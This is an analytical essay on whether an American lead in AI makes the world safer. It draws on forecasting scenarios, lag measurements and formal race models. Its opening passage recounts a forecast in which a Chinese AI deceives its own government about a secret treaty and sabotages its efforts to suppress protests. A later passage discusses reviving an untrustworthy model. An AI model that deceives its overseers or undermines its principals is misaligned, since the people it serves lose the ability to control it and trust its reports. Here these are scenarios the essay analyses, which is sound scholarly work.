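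They then write a "decoy" treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. To enforce it, both countries replace their chips in step with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will also enforce the secret bargain. The American AI reports all of this to the White House, while the Chinese one tells Beijing only about the decoy.

In 2030 protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. A bloodless coup and elections follow. Other conflicts are settled in America's favour, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding but "obvious U.S. control".

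The treaty partly works as a settlement, since tensions fall as soon as the chip replacement begins and neither side can gain by backing out halfway. But the Chinese leaders agree to terms that nobody intends to keep, and they lose what they most wanted to protect. The treaty establishes American dominance in a way that fits the coercive strand of hegemonic stability theory.

America's victory in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 depends on its AI's loyalty as well as its lead. The race ending has almost the same treaty, with the same kind of jointly designed AI, but neither country's AI is loyal and the humans on both sides lose. In the slowdown ending, only America's AI is loyal. Neither ending shows what would happen if both were loyal. A Chinese AI that served its government would presumably have insisted on that government's survival, and the new chips would then have enforced a real settlement.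 The chips could even have solved the commitment problem, since neither side could easily have broken its word later.

However, the American lead contributes to China's failure. DeepCent suspects that its model is untrustworthy but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so Beijing approves a quick fix and hopes it will work.

*AI 2027* also leaves open who ends up controlling the world government's AI. Immediately after the slowdown, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, controls it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members could plausibly give this power up to Congress and eventually the public, or keep it indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a programme about *AI 2040*, summarise the ending as an irreversible concentration of power, which is gloomier than the original. Kindleberger asked whether a leading state would be willing to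 serve the common good, and in this scenario the answer could depend on the committee's 10 to 20 members.

*AI 2027* presents this ending as a forecast, not a recommendation. Its authors endorse the decision to slow down but not many of the decisions that follow, and they admit to optimistic assumptions about how quickly researchers could make AI trustworthy. They also observe that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for a similar outcome, and ask both companies to describe their own idea of success. Anthropic's 2028 paper, published thirteen months later, covers the lead but not what happens once somebody has superintelligence. The forecasters give their own recommendation in *AI 2040*.

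### Why the forecasters expected America to stay ahead

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a post defending the forecast, attributes the American lead almost entirely to compute. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. But American chips were spread across many companies. If China put most of its chips into one project, that project would have about 10 percent of the world total, and the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent. The post infers from these shares that Chinese models would lag by three to six months.

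The fivefold advantage is therefore between countries, and OpenBrain has it over DeepCent only after the president has shut down OpenBrain's American competitors. Without that step, its advantage is about twofold. The post also says China never quite closes the gap, although China does close it for a while in the slowdown ending.

China's larger supply of engineers does not change the forecast much. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra talent brings rapidly diminishing returns. In the project's model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as today's best, would speed up progress by a factor of only 25, so having two to four times America's talent would make little difference.

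America's advantage depends heavily on timing, though. With weak enforcement of chip controls, the AI Futures Project expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, a large lead could last until 2035 or beyond. If AI began to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position. In a 2026 update, the project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, near the end of the period when it thought America's advantage was safest.

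The project would still prefer both countries to stop racing. Its argument for chip controls is addressed to people who want America to win.

Competition inside America has also turned out closer than AI 2027 assumed. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. A company in that position can't use America's lead over China to slow down for safety on its own, because its American rivals would overtake it long before China caught up. A government would have to slow all three companies down together or merge them.

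### A national project and its seven ways to fail

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) bases a scenario called the US National Project on the hopes of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider the plan extremely dangerous but think the US government may well try it.

The US government takes increasing control of American AI development and tries to keep the technology from China, hostile states and terrorists. Its AI systems then automate AI research and build superintelligence. If that superintelligence obeys its makers, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, shuts down competing projects and may force other countries to accept an American-led order.

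This scenario also follows the coercive strand, more purely than *AI 2027* does. It would supply one public good by keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low. They rate the risks of loss of control, a lasting bad regime and war as high, but the risk of war as only medium if private companies carry on with little regulation.

They list seven ways in which the project could fail, in roughly the order in which they might happen:

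1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous AI reaches terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project provokes a war or mutual sabotage.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or better methods.
5. People lose control of the AI.
6. Superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage.
7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the government proves unable to use it at all.

Any one of these would prevent success. Even with an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each, the project would have a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding all seven. At 80 percent each, that chance would fall to about one in five.

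The project also faces the trap that Katzke and Futerman described, because a superintelligence able to defeat nuclear deterrence would give rivals a reason to act before it arrived. Barnett and Scher's examples include Russia threatening nuclear war to stop AI from automating its own improvement.

### When catching up is hard, and when it is easy

In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which Kritik Bakis reprints in full, Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions about superintelligence, ease of copying and China's strategy. America could have a clear lead in four of them.

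In World One, superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. America might reach superintelligence first and would then have to decide whether to stop others from following. The essay also suggests a mutual restraint agreement, though one that would probably be fragile.

World Two is the same except that China is not racing. America is alone in the lead, and its main problem is how to use that position. It can slow down for safety, share AI selectively with its allies, and try to earn trust as it did after 1945. This is close to Kindleberger's benevolent hegemon, though Sullivan and Feldman expect the task to be much harder today.

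World Six is similar but has no superintelligence. America has time to work on safety and new medicines while China concentrates on applications. Hegemonic stability theory fits this world best, because America has the means to lead and China has little reason to fear for its survival.

In World Four, superintelligence is possible and China is not racing, but catching up is easy, so America's lead is brief. America could use the time to strengthen its defences or to block everyone else. The motive for preventive action shifts from Beijing to Washington, because China can expect to catch up while America knows its advantage will soon disappear.

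| Question | US National Project | World Two: catching up is hard | World Four: catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does the gap move? | AI research by AI widens it until it is decisive | It widens while China holds back | It opens, then closes as others copy |
| What does the trailing state do? | Races, sabotages or threatens war | Holds back, then probably races | Copies, and sells cheap AI and robots abroad |
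| Who pays for safety? | America, but the rush leaves little time for it | America, by slowing down | America, by building defences |
| Why do others comply? | Force, with some benefits to placate them | Trust in America and access to its AI | They may not, unless America blocks them |
| What keeps the ending in place? | American control of AI everywhere | The difficulty of catching up | Very little |

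China is not racing in three of the four worlds, so most of these comfortable leads depend on a decision that Beijing could reverse. Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence in World Two. World Two would then become World One, with America already ahead, and the benevolent hegemon would face a frightened rival.

RAND, an American research organisation, has a similar set of scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, arranges eight futures by how centralised AGI development is and by the geopolitical outcome. A RAND newsletter introducing them, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), includes one called The New '90s.

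The name recalls the decade after the Soviet collapse, the best modern example of a wide and peaceful power gap. For the 1990s, the answers to the five questions are reassuring. The gap opened because the Soviet Union fell apart. Russia sought Western loans and kept its nuclear weapons, America could easily afford to lead, and many countries wanted its markets and protection. The arrangement lasted until China had grown strong. But the 1990s are a poor guide to the years in which an AI lead opens up. Russia declined because of its own failures, and its leaders did not expect an American invention to make their weapons useless. In most AI scenarios, China is still strong and growing when it learns that it is about to lose.

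### If Beijing acts in December 2027

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, compares this danger to hearing that a rival will have nuclear weapons next year. A country in that position must either surrender or "try some desperate gambit" to destroy the programme. China reaches this point in December 2027 of the slowdown ending, when it is already preparing to invade Taiwan and considering war over AI, but it neither invades nor goes to war.

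In *AI 2027*, taking Taiwan would come too late to help China much, because superintelligence is only four months away. It would cut off new chips but leave OpenBrain with half of the world's existing AI compute. An earlier invasion would matter more. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, an alternative version, China invades in late 2026 because its older and smuggled chips can't keep up. Even so, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that America might keep its advantage, since it would stop selling chips to China and would still have factories at home. The result would depend on which country could expand production faster.

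A December attack would therefore have to hit data centres, and it would need to disable four fifths of OpenBrain's compute to reduce the company to DeepCent's level. America would probably strike back, and more than half of China's AI compute is at a single site beside the world's largest nuclear power station. The war could quickly escalate well beyond attacks on computers.

The attack would also put the slowdown at risk. In December OpenBrain depends on Safer-1, and the first model that is both capable and trustworthy is still a month away. But OpenBrain also has frozen copies of Agent-4, which does research more than three times as fast as Safer-1. A president who had just lost many of his data centres would be under great pressure to switch Agent-4 back on. If he gave in, the slowdown ending would turn into the race ending, with an AI that nobody controls running the American war effort.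 A comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* makes a related argument about the loss of Taiwan's chips, that if the two countries had equal compute, neither would have a lead to give up when its AI proved untrustworthy.

A smaller attack might have a better result. China wants a mutual slowdown, and a few damaged data centres might persuade Washington that the threat of war is real. The two countries could then switch off their chips and let inspectors verify it, as their diplomats have already discussed. People would have more time to make AI safe, and the Chinese government would survive. But there would be no American-led world government in 2030, and the ending would look more like *AI 2040*.

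*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring such conflicts by making the AI industry more resilient. If OpenBrain could lose several data centres and still stay ahead, Beijing would have less to gain from attacking, and the president would have less reason to bring back Agent-4.

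## How large the American lead is and whether it becomes national power

Estimates made during 2026 put the best Chinese AI models roughly two to eight months behind the best American ones, well short of the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's good scenario. America's advantage in chips is much larger. Some political scientists think adoption matters more than models or chips, but the data on it are the poorest of the three.

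### Counting back to an American model

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared Kimi with closed models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka measured the lag as the 93 days between the day a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached 337 and 3 December.

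The size of the American lead depends on when it is measured. Moonshot was 64 days behind when it published the model's weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and on that date it was 52 days behind.

Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Laboratories in both countries may also have reached these scores earlier with models they have not released.

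Epoch AI, a research group, compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines many tests. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI's only figure for 2026 is for open models, and most of the best open models are Chinese. In data running to May, open models were four months behind on average.

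The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a longer lag. It calculates a model's chance of succeeding at a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI (2026) fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, drew a trend line through each country's leading models, and measured the time between the lines at equal ability. It estimated that V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

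On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

### Why the same model can be two months behind or eight

The table shows how far behind two Chinese models were at release, by three kinds of evidence. The middle column comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which counts back on Artificial Analysis's main index much as Raschka does. In the last column, the figures for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, follow from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

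| Model | Developer's own results | Artificial Analysis index | CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 2 months | 2.2 months | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 2 months or less, on coding | 3.4 months | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train it on the answers by accident. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a public mathematics contest, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

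The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated, because companies release models every few months and two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods. Counting back to the first American model that scored higher than the Chinese one makes the lag too short, counting back to the last one that scored lower makes it too long, and comparing smooth trend lines gives a figure in between. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, while GPT-5 had fallen just short of it more than eight months earlier. Raschka uses the first method and CAISI the third, so their estimates would differ somewhat even if they used the same tests.

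Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of that error probably affects all the models alike, but a difference of a month or two between estimates is within the margin of error.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent. When two models both score in the nineties, the percentage gap is small even if they differ widely on harder work.

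CAISI's figure is the better guide to how Chinese models perform on unfamiliar tasks, but Raschka's is more recent. Both fall within a range of three to eight months, and the actual lead is probably closer to the middle of that range than to either end. *On Kimi K3*, a review of the model Moonshot released in July, informally estimated a similar lead of at least four months, with a best guess of six.

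### Shorter lags and denser months

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that until July, American officials and company leaders took comfort in estimates that the American lead was six to twelve months. Most estimates tracked over time have shrunk since then. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months in a more recent analysis.

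The lag can also change sharply within weeks. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as expecting the new Kimi to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, after a new round of American releases, Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). China's chips and engineers can hardly have changed much in six weeks, so reports that the gap has closed or reopened depend heavily on which side released a model most recently.

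A shorter lag in months can also mean a wider gap in ability. *On Kimi K3* says "the months are denser now". Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points a year on its index after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. A four-month lag at the new rate is therefore a gap of 4.7 points, larger than the 3.5 points that a seven-month lag represented at the old rate.

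The American lead in the abilities that matter most to armed forces may differ from the average lead. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that in July Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a hacking test on which the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. CAISI cautioned that its estimate for Kimi K3 rested on a single set of 41 tasks. GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested on more hacking tasks, had a shorter lag in hacking than overall.

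### Twenty-five times, eleven times or five

Anthropic cites two compute figures to support its case for a widening American lead. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans found that Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimated that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

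The first figure compares Nvidia's and Huawei's planned output, measured by raw processing speed. It excludes chips made by Google, Amazon and Huawei's Chinese competitors, as well as the chips each country already has. The share can fall while Chinese output rises, as long as Nvidia's output grows faster.

The second figure is a forecast that depends on a policy, so it does not measure the present lead. The AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024, which counted chips in use, put America's computing power at about five times China's.

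These ratios differ less than they seem to, because even a small leak of compute to China changes them greatly. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 units of compute, Huawei makes 4, and Americans use everything that does not reach China. With no leak, America has 25 times as much as China. If Chinese companies smuggle or rent 5 of Nvidia's 100 units, the ratio is 95 to 9, or about 11. If they get 13, it is 87 to 17, or about five. Anthropic's figures are therefore plausible for what China can make, but they overstate America's lead in the compute each country can use. Leaks do happen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

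Renting computing power was the larger legal route for Chinese firms, and Washington has now restricted it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

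That would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good as before. A company that is two months behind when it releases a model, and releases one every six months, will be eight months behind just before the next. If it releases one a year, it will be 14 months behind. Other Chinese developers could release models in between, and officials may grant licences, so the effect on China as a whole should be smaller. The estimate also comes from people with a reason to complain. Still, the rule closes one of the gaps that Anthropic blamed for the tight race, so 2027 will be a fair test of Anthropic's argument that chips decide the lead in models.

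### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the contest over the best model is the wrong one to watch. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which are useful in almost every industry and keep improving. Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading such a technology through its whole economy than by dominating the new industries of its time, which is how many accounts explain the rise of great powers. Spreading the technology raises productivity in many industries at once, and the gains continue for decades. In Ding's theory, military power follows from economic power.

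The technology spreads slowly. A factory that bought an electric motor had to change its layout before the motor was much use, and somebody had to know how to do it. Ding therefore strongly emphasizes ordinary engineers. A country with a few brilliant laboratories but not enough people to adapt their inventions will lose to a country with weaker laboratories and plenty of such people.

Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics who could apply iron machinery across different trades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the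 United States. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because computers spread further through the American economy.

Three cases are a small sample, and America had other advantages, including its size. But Germany and Japan each led in a celebrated industry without becoming the leading power, which casts doubt on the idea that having the best AI models would by itself bring dominance.

In ChinAI, Ding applies the theory to Anthropic's 2028 paper. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability in weeks. Ding replies that he has found long delays in more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and its main effects came through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. Anthropic supports its estimate by discussing how quickly the armies in Ukraine develop and test equipment, but Ding thinks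 people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

He also rejects the fear that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people efficiently between civilian and military work, although many Americans assume the reverse. The two sides are also less separate than Anthropic's scenarios imply, since the American company Perplexity has offered its customers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

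Timing is the root of the disagreement. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and the 2028 paper has moved the date back. If the effect on national power is ten years away or more, Ding argues, the disadvantages of chip controls become more important. (He separately doubts that a large lead makes AI safer.)

The cloud figure is a useful but indirect indicator of AI adoption. A company can start using a chatbot without much of the preparation that moving to the cloud requires, and Beijing has made AI adoption a national programme. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, China leads in robots and the United States leads in private AI investment, at $285.9 billion. Nobody seems to have measured the adoption gap in a way that can be compared with the lag in models, so Ding's claim that America leads in adoption is reasonable but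 far from certain.

### Five ways for AI to change the balance

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, assumes that human-level general AI is about to arrive or already exists. It finds that even then, such AI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would need to find valuable tasks that the AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail to find any.

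CNAS sets out five routes by which such AI could alter the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- AI that escapes control or pursues the wrong goals on a large scale
- political effects at home and abroad

Only the first three clearly benefit the leader, and a lead could also reduce a country's power. An accident would probably hurt the country with the most advanced systems first. A government that let AI destroy millions of jobs could face social breakdown at home, which is why CNAS recommends programmes to cushion that shock.

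The think tank is also unsure whether anyone will know when a lead has become important. It describes four phases, from both countries pursuing human-level AI to both having it, and warns that the phases may blur together if the technology's arrival is neither sudden nor visible. Its advice to Washington includes rehearsing when America might intervene to stop China, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. Preparing to catch up this way makes sense only if a lead can be lost, and Beijing could make the same plan.

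Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept more of the technologists' case than Ding does. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Most measures of the American lead use checkable tasks. Running a ministry or planning a campaign is open-ended, so these measures may overstate the American lead in the work that governments most need done.

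### If AI speeds up its own development

The main reply to Ding is that no earlier technology could do research or install itself. Electric motors, for example, did not design better motors or rearrange the factory. A commenter on his newsletter makes this objection and complains that Ding gives the possibility of AI improving itself about one sentence. That is a little unfair, because Ding discusses an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers set out to build a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their jobs had to become designing instructions and feedback for it. Ding thinks repeating such adjustments across an economy or an army would take a long time.

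A lead of a few months could become a large lead in capability if AI speeds up research. Suppose China follows the same path as America three months behind, and the best models improve by 14 points a year, so the gap is 3.5 points. American AI then becomes good enough to make research five times as fast. China reaches the same stage three months later and speeds up too, but by then the gap has grown to 17.5 points, which is 15 months of progress at the old speed. China is still three months behind. If it also has much less compute, its research speeds up by less and it falls further behind in time as well. If progress runs into a limit, China reaches that limit three months after America and the gap disappears.

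Some evidence now supports the first step. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert chose the experiments, and the same coding system ran them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend continued, a laboratory restricted to models three months old would get half as much from each experiment as one using the newest models. An elevenfold advantage in compute would then be equivalent to a 22-fold one, at least for choosing experiments.

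Eight tasks are a narrow base for such a calculation, and choosing experiments is only part of research. There was also little sign in 2026 that the leaders were pulling away. AI became much better at research during the year, yet most estimates of the lag in months stayed level or fell. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at 8 index points in early 2026, compared with an earlier average of about 7. Anthropic attributes the followers' ability to keep up to distillation, but 佘 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

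The other half of the reply concerns adoption, where the sceptics' case is weaker. Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is evidence about adoption as well as ability, because customers have to find a use for what they buy. Stewart adds that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology.

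Even Todd, who is bullish about AI, predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 percent by September. But the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, which supports Ding's complaint about Amodei's dates. Fast sales also do not mean that productivity is already high. Many firms bought computers in the 1980s, long before the purchases had a measurable effect on national output.

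Ding's timescale of decades now looks too long for AI, while Anthropic's timescale of weeks applies at most to software that an organisation is already set up to use. Adoption within several years would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but it would still take longer than the present lead in models. A follower three to eight months behind would then have most of the adoption period to catch up.

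### The gap that each theory needs

Hegemonic stability theory applies if the leader has something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. A lead of a few months in models does not meet this condition, because a government that Washington shut out could download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But that model takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for an ordinary computer (问舟 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). American leverage therefore lies mostly in chips and data centres. The United States and its allies dominate these enough for the coercive version of the theory to apply, and the benevolent version could apply if they chose to share.

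Power transition theory is concerned with national power, so the gap in AI adoption matters more to it than the gap in model quality. If Ding is right that China's low use of cloud computing implies slow AI adoption, China is further from parity than its models' test scores suggest. If Beijing's adoption programme works and its strength in robots carries over to AI, China could approach parity in national power while its models were still behind. American officials who watched only the test scores would not see that happening.

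According to the theory, preventive war requires a large shift in power that the declining state expects to come quickly. By Powell's formula, spreading the earlier example's drop of 0.35 over ten yearly steps would lower the destruction needed to deter an attack from about a quarter of what is at stake to about 3 percent. Slow diffusion therefore reduces the risk of preventive war even if America ends up far ahead. Only a compounding AI lead, in which a few months turn into an unbridgeable gap, would put China in the position of the declining state in that example.

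Chips could create a milder version of the same danger. A government that read Anthropic's figures would learn that Huawei's output would halve relative to Nvidia's within a year, just as the rule on rented chips took effect. Taiwan is the obvious place for it to act. But Stewart reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, so a war that stopped production in Taiwan would probably set China back more than the United States.

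## Whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both want a long American lead, partly to give developers time to make AI safe. This works only if the leader is both able and willing to slow down. Formal models of technology races show when a leader can slow down without being overtaken, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 gives some idea of whether they want to.

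### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

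A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. If the leader is too careful, the laggard can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. With a capability gap of 0.3 and a leader at safety 0.6, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win. Winning is then worth about 0.3 to it, since that is the chance that its AI works. If enmity is 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.3, so 0.6 is the most careful the leader can be without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A safety of 0.6 leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

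The model measures the gap against what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If that would save a developer ten months, a gap of 0.3 is a lead of three months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would then be a gap of 1.2 to 2.4, which is larger than any enmity the model allows, so the leader could be completely safe. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that a lead increases safety. The model assumes that precautions work if a team takes enough of them, and it leaves out rivals who would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

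A big lead also reduces the leader's incentive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country that races while its rival pauses, which improves its odds of winning but gives up some safety (15 percent in the paper's main case). With the model's uncertainty term set at 0.1, a country that starts level raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A country that starts 0.3 ahead raises its chance only from 95 to 99 percent, probably too little to justify the danger. The country behind could raise its chance from 5 to 18 percent, so it has more reason to race than the leader does.

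### How a country wins its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* models the leader's safety as its lead divided by enmity, so enmity matters as much as the lead. Suppose the leader widens its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 through sabotage and talk of permanent superiority, and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Its safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5 because enmity grew by 60 percent and the lead by only a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 50 percent. The larger lead would have made the leader safer only if enmity had stayed below about 0.67.

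| Gap | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.8 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Measures that lengthen an American lead probably differ a lot in how much hostility they cause. Better security against theft widens the gap and gives Beijing little to complain about. Chip controls cause more resentment, and the sabotage in the AI Futures Project's Plan B would cause more still. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference and shared benefits would reduce enmity directly, if Beijing believed it. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so we can't use the model to determine whether a particular chip rule makes the leader safer, but the model does imply that enmity matters as well as the length of the lead.

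### When better information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. If each knows only its own, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. The table gives the chance of disaster when two teams compete, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and the maximum shown.

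| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing neither team's capability is safest because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. When capabilities vary widely, as in the lower two rows, full knowledge is the most dangerous. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks only when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, whereas teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever the top two are close, which happens more often. More competitors increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 23 percent in the last row rises to 45 percent.

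This result depends on the state with the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that a state's chance of winning depends on its advantage in score and on how decisive the race is. An advantage of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 86 percent when it is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting then raises the chance of winning by a lot. Knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, this effect reverses at a decisiveness of about 6.

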